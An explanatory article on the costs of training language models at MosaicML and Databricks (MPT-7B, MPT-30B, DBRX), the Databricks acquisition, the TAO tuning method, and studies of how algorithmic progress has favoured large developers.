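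The company gave the cost as about $200,000, and the arithmetic agrees:

440 chips × 228 hours × $2 = $200,640

This cost covers only the final training run. It leaves out staff, collecting and cleaning the text, and trial runs, including tests of different mixes of data. Frankle joked that he had tried to use all the GPUs for those tests. MosaicML built the MPT-7B models in a few weeks, but with tools that had taken it two years to develop.

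MosaicML deliberately trained MPT-7B on more text than was compute-optimal. The Chinchilla rule called for about 140 billion tokens, and MosaicML used seven times as many. A small model trained for longer costs more to train than a compute-optimal model of the same quality, but it is cheaper to run, and people can run it at home. In MosaicML's own tests, MPT-7B matched LLaMA-7B, a Meta model trained on as much text, and each model scored highest on six of the twelve tasks.

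### MPT-30B as a test of the estimate

In June 2023 MosaicML released MPT-30B, which had the same number of parameters as the model in the 2022 estimate. Rao told VentureBeat that it had cost $700,000 to train, about 55% more than the estimate. But Databricks' *MPT-30B* reports that the model was trained on 1.05 trillion tokens, while the estimate was for 610 billion. Training on the larger number takes 1.72 times the computation, which would raise the 2022 estimate to about $775,000. Rao's figure is 10% lower than that.

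VentureBeat does not give the hourly price behind Rao's figure. At the 46% utilization MosaicML reported, the first trillion tokens would take about 350,000 A100-hours, which would cost $700,000 at the May 2023 rate of $2 an hour, or $870,000 at the $2.50 the company was charging by late June. A short final stage on newer H100 chips would add roughly $35,000. Even the higher total is within a fifth of $775,000, so the 2022 estimate was about right on cost.

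The evidence on quality is weaker. MPT-30B beat GPT-3's published scores on six of nine tasks with 60% of the computation, but this does not show that the cheaper 610-billion-token recipe would have matched GPT-3. The two models also learned from different text. MosaicML's *mpt-30b*, the model's documentation, lists ten sources, including computer code and web pages collected after GPT-3's release. Better text may account for some of the improvement. GPT-3's quality is also a low standard now. Epoch AI's *MPT-30B* ranks the model 232nd of the 248 it tracks.

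Books made up 3% of MPT-30B's training text. A group of authors is suing MosaicML and Databricks over book collections that MosaicML has admitted downloading. Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss the case. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) lists a hearing on 18 December 2026 on whether the judge can decide the case without a trial.

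### "Myth busting"

When asked on The Stack Overflow Podcast how MosaicML reduced costs, Venigalla said that a big part was "a little bit of myth busting" and making good software easier to use. People believed that training cost millions, and the company published tables showing that it often cost hundreds of thousands or less. The tables didn't lower the price of training, but they could widen access without any new algorithm, because a company that wrongly thinks it can't afford a model won't train one.

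*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) independently supports Venigalla's point about software. It reports that Pythia-1B, an openly available language model, could be trained in 72 GPU-days instead of the original 192. The reduction came from testing combinations of known optimizations, much as MosaicML had done.

Frankle described the speedups to the podcast as "5% here, 5% there". If 5% gains multiplied perfectly, doubling the speed would take 14 of them, and reaching the sevenfold ResNet-50 result would take about 40. His description fits the patient work on recipes, but a few gains were much larger. Venigalla told Latent Space that FlashAttention alone made training almost twice as fast. Stanford researchers had invented it, and it gives the same results as ordinary attention, so it is a better implementation rather than a change to the training algorithm.

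Frankle and Venigalla hoped to train a model of GPT-3 quality for $100,000 by the end of 2023, though Frankle stressed in May that they had not done it yet. Venigalla expected much of the saving to come from Nvidia's H100 chip. When MosaicML moved MPT-30B to H100s, each one did 2.44 times as much work as an A100. But the company charged twice as much per hour for an H100, so the cost of the same work fell by only 18%.

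### Models as advertisements

Many of the models MosaicML trained for customers never became public. Frankle said the company needed to show that it could train good ones, especially after a critic on Twitter asked for proof. He called MPT-7B a demo. On the day of its release, the blogger Willison (2023) likewise wrote that MosaicML was publishing the models mainly to show how inexpensive and powerful its training service was.

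The published costs also worked as price quotes, because MosaicML calculated them from what it charged customers. Frankle expected most customers to use MPT-7B's code and settings to train a model on their own data, and few to start from its finished weights. Replit, which makes a programming tool, had already trained a model this way. It came to MosaicML while MPT was still in progress and wanted a code model within days. MosaicML gave it the MPT setup, and the training took three days, according to AIwire's *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs* (2023).

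A low starting price could lead to much larger sales. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model twice as large needs twice as much text, so it costs four times as much to train. Frankle advised customers to start small and move to larger models only as long as the results justified the expense. He told The Stack Overflow Podcast that no customer had stopped moving up yet.

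## What became of the mission after the sale to Databricks

Frankle told Madrona that Replit's successful training run quickly brought in probably a dozen other customers. By June 2023 MosaicML had about $20 million in annual recurring revenue, and Databricks agreed to buy it for about $1.3 billion. Holmes noted in *How Databricks CEO Justifies Paying $1.3 Billion for a Young AI Startup* that the price was 65 times the revenue and that the deal looked overpriced.

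The $1.3 billion included retention packages for employees. The purchase was a stock deal, according to *Databricks says it's buying MosaicML in a bid to 'democratize A.I.'* (Beltran, 2023), and Databricks was still private in December 2025. The sellers' gains therefore depended on what Databricks shares would eventually be worth.

Databricks (2023) announced that the two companies would let any organization build and own AI models using its own data. The announcement cited 3.3 million downloads of MPT-7B, so MosaicML's free models had impressed Databricks as well as customers. The sale gave Databricks a team that could train such models and opened a far larger market to MosaicML. In UX Magazine's *Nuclear Fusion, No Power Lines*, Frankle said that Databricks had 12,000 customers and gave him more influence on the world than MosaicML could. When the interviewer suggested that selling had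 been unselfish, Frankle pointed to the price Databricks had paid.

The first months were hard. Frankle compared joining Databricks to going from a bicycle to a high-performance sports car, according to Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks, Masterclass Edition*. His academic training had not prepared him for a company with thousands of employees and a large sales force.

Frankle is now Databricks' chief AI scientist. In a 2026 interview with Hiner, *Why Databricks rejects AI lock-in*, he calls himself the company's "risk budget". His lab has more than thirty researchers, according to UX Magazine's biography, about twice as many as his team at MosaicML. Tang is also still at Databricks, as chief technology officer for neural networks, and is responsible for the company's AI products, according to Databricks' *Hanlin Tang*.

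Rao has gone back to hardware, a change of mind for someone who started MosaicML partly because he thought Nvidia had largely won the hardware contest. He is chief executive of Unconventional AI, and Carbin is a cofounder. The company is working on analog computers, which calculate with continuous physical quantities instead of ones and zeros. a16z's *Investing in Unconventional*, by one of its investors, calls this "an incredibly ambitious bet". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation* says that Rao wants machines as efficient as biology. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series* that the company introduced Un-0, a series of models based on oscillators, in June 2026.

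### What DBRX cost

DBRX, a language model that Databricks released openly in March 2024, was a test of whether the team could keep training cheap at a larger scale. Databricks said at the time that the training run had cost $10 million. But in June 2026 its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi* that the company had spent about $20 million on the cluster of chips, and that only about $4 million of that paid for the run that produced DBRX.

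The other $16 million went on idle chips, smaller training runs and mistakes that came from inexperience. The smaller runs were necessary to avoid training a model for a month and then discovering that it was bad. Ghodsi said you have to "work your way up to it". Idle time is harder to see in published figures, because a company can report 40% hardware utilization for a run while also paying for chips that sit unused between runs.

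The original $10 million was therefore two and a half times the cost of the final run and half the cost of the cluster. The whole DBRX effort cost five times as much as the final run. At that ratio, MPT-7B, whose final run cost $200,000, would have cost $1 million in total, but the ratio probably varies a lot. A team working at a new scale has to pay to learn what works, while a customer who copies a finished recipe can avoid much of that expense.

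The cost of a final training run is best understood as the price of repeating that run once someone knows how to do it. It is therefore useful for comparing two training methods, but a company that budgets only for the final run may run out of money before reaching it.

Frankle told UX Magazine that the largest developers buy 100,000 GPUs to make more attempts, and that a single model doesn't need them all. He thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that good scientists with fewer resources can also succeed if they have time to work carefully. Faster training methods help in both cases because they also make experiments cheaper.

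The $20 million covers only the cluster. Frankle told Madrona his best guess was that Meta spent $50 million on computation for its original Llama 3 models and $250 million on data annotation, in which people write and grade examples. If he is right, halving the cost of computation would have reduced the total by only about 8%.

### From training models to adapting them

By early 2025 Frankle no longer thought most customers needed what MosaicML had originally sold. "You don't need to pre-train anymore," he told Madrona. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a large amount of general text. Companies could now download good models for free and adapt them instead. He conceded that pre-training had never been quite for everyone.

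Ghodsi gave a commercial reason for the same shift. He told Nolan (2025), in *How Databricks could achieve a trillion dollar valuation*, that AI with general knowledge is "a commodity" and that the difficult part is making it understand a company's private data. Databricks has announced in a series of posts that it now also offers customers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In 2021, MosaicML wanted customers to train their own models, so selling other companies' models would have been an odd business for it. Frankle nevertheless says the mission is the same, because he still wants each company to shape AI around its own data and needs.

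Frankle advises customers to start with the cheapest technique and move up only if tests show they need to. The first step is to write better instructions for an existing model. The next is usually to let the model look up relevant documents, according to TubeGraph, a machine-made summary of one of his podcast interviews. The third is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a particular task. Frankle told UX Magazine that some people will never need to train again but that many of his customers still fine-tune. Training a new model from scratch is for the few who have either experienced staff and many GPUs or the time for long, careful research.

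Fine-tuning usually requires thousands of questions with correct answers (labels), and few companies have them. According to VentureBeat's *The TAO of data*, collecting and labeling such data takes months. In 2025 Frankle and his colleagues introduced test-time adaptive optimization (TAO), which needs only the questions. Databricks' *TAO* describes the method in four stages.

Suppose a company wants a model that turns employees' questions into database queries:

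1. The company collects several thousand questions, perhaps from an AI tool its employees already use. The model writes several different queries for each one.
2. A scoring program grades the queries. Databricks trained a separate model for this, called DBRM, and customers can add rules of their own, such as a penalty for queries that don't run.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring queries more likely.
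4. Employees use the improved model, and their new questions become material for another round.

"Test-time compute" is the extra computation a model uses to work out an answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini use it every time someone asks a question, and on Databricks' tasks o3-mini produced 5 to 10 times as many tokens as the other models. TAO uses it only during tuning, so the tuned model costs the same to run as it did before.

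Databricks tested TAO on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using questions about financial documents, database queries and a set of its own business tasks. On all three tests, both models did better with TAO than with ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of labeled examples, and came close to GPT-4o and o3-mini. In a broader test using 175,000 prompts from many kinds of work, the average score rose by 2.4 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and by 4 points for the older Llama 3.1 70B, but coding did not improve.

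These are the company's own results, and one of the three main tests was internal. The 7,200 questions the company used to fine-tune the models for the financial test were synthetic, so that comparison doesn't show that TAO beats fine-tuning on examples written by experts. The method also depends on the scoring program, because if the program scores wrong answers above right ones, the model will learn to give wrong answers.

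Composer saved money by reducing the computation in a training run, whereas TAO adds computation to avoid paying people for labels. Quality improves as the company spends more on that computation. TAO can also save money if a small tuned model replaces an expensive one. Whether it is cheaper overall depends on how often people use the model, because the company pays for the tuning once and saves a little on every answer.

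### What Frankle thinks of the earlier work

Frankle now finds much of the efficiency research from his doctoral years "quaint", according to Radical Ventures. Sparse training, in which most of a network's weights are zero from the start, proved difficult at scale, and finding winning lottery tickets took too much computation. He told UX Magazine that the lottery ticket paper had excited many graduate students, and asked, "Who the hell cares?" He was prouder of an earlier report on how US police use facial recognition, because it had changed laws.

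He used the same word, "quaint", for the MPT models in his interview with Madrona, a year and a half after their release. By then Meta had released a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 870 times as much computation as training MPT-7B, by the formula used for GPT-3.

Frankle still defends the way his team worked. He said that OpenAI believed in scale while MosaicML believed in rigor, by which he meant testing ideas carefully and making steady progress. He admitted that this was not always the fastest way. When the interviewer suggested that MosaicML had anticipated Chinchilla, Frankle said that the company had in fact followed it.

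Frankle sees careful measurement as the biggest remaining problem for customers. In the Radical Ventures talk, he said that large companies have plenty of skilled people but often can't tell whether an AI system is reliable enough to use. He had said in 2023 that nobody knew how to evaluate language models properly. Better models have not solved this, so it is still hard for customers to check claims of equal quality at lower cost.

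### Who benefited from better algorithms

MosaicML expected better algorithms to help people with small budgets. The most direct test of that idea is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tried to find out which improvements were responsible.

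The team started with small models, removing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9-fold. MosaicML had met the same composition problem with its own recipes.

The researchers then compared two network designs at different sizes. One was the Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and MPT. The other was the LSTM, an older design that Transformers largely replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 gave these gains:

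Transformer (352) × Chinchilla scaling (3.7) × everything else (2.6) ≈ 3,400

The first two account for most of the total, and both help more at larger scales. At the small scale of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's Law. They conclude that large developers have benefited more than small ones.

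MosaicML's customers were still large enough to benefit. An A100 at 40% utilization does 10¹⁶ operations in about 80 seconds. Training MPT-7B took about 4 × 10²², roughly three times the level the researchers used for 2023, so a company with $200,000 could get nearly all the gains that a much richer one could. The finding matters more for students with a single GPU, although even they can do about 10¹⁹ operations in a day. At that scale, the Transformer's advantage is 20 to 50 times, according to another estimate the researchers cite.

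The result is less favorable to MosaicML's method of combining many small improvements, since the study includes such improvements in the factor of 2.6. But the study counts only arithmetic operations, so it leaves out better use of the chips and FlashAttention, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Together these made up a large part of MosaicML's savings. The 352-fold figure is also uncertain, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

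*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favored large scales. It contrasts two simple models, in which C is an AI system's capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computation used in training:

usual model: C = A × T

extreme scale-dependent model: C = min(A, T) × T

In the second model, min(A, T) means the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, C stays at 100 when A improves from 10 to 100. If T is 100, the same improvement raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. A small developer with excellent algorithms would gain little from them until it could afford more computation.

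The paper suggests another explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building larger models and trying to improve them. If so, small developers fell behind partly because less research went into their problems, and more work like MosaicML's could have helped them.

The leading developers spent more on training even as better algorithms made each dollar go further, because larger models were worth the extra money. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. If chips improved at the Moore's Law rate of about 1.4-fold a year, spending on each model still rose almost threefold a year.

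Spending has still grown much more slowly than some people expected. One extrapolation from 2022 put the cost of the largest training run of 2026 above the annual output of the US economy, about $30 trillion. To reach that from Rao's estimate of $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, costs would have had to rise more than 13-fold every year. At threefold a year, they would reach less than $4 billion. This calculation is rough, and the cost of the very largest runs may have grown faster than the average, but the forecast was wrong by a factor of thousands. It depended on rapid early growth continuing long after training runs became too expensive for anyone to pay for.

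*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) offers a more hopeful view for people with small budgets. It argues that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones because extra computation brings diminishing returns. The Chinchilla formula does include diminishing returns, but a small difference in loss can still matter on a difficult task.

People with small budgets have gained access to much better models, though mostly by adapting free ones rather than through the cheaper training MosaicML planned. A company that could never afford to train a 405-billion-parameter model can download Meta's and adapt it. Frankle told Madrona that he used to have to build a model before he could work with one, and "now, I already start way ahead". Adapting a free model is cheaper than even the most efficient training run, but it depends on large developers continuing to give their models away.
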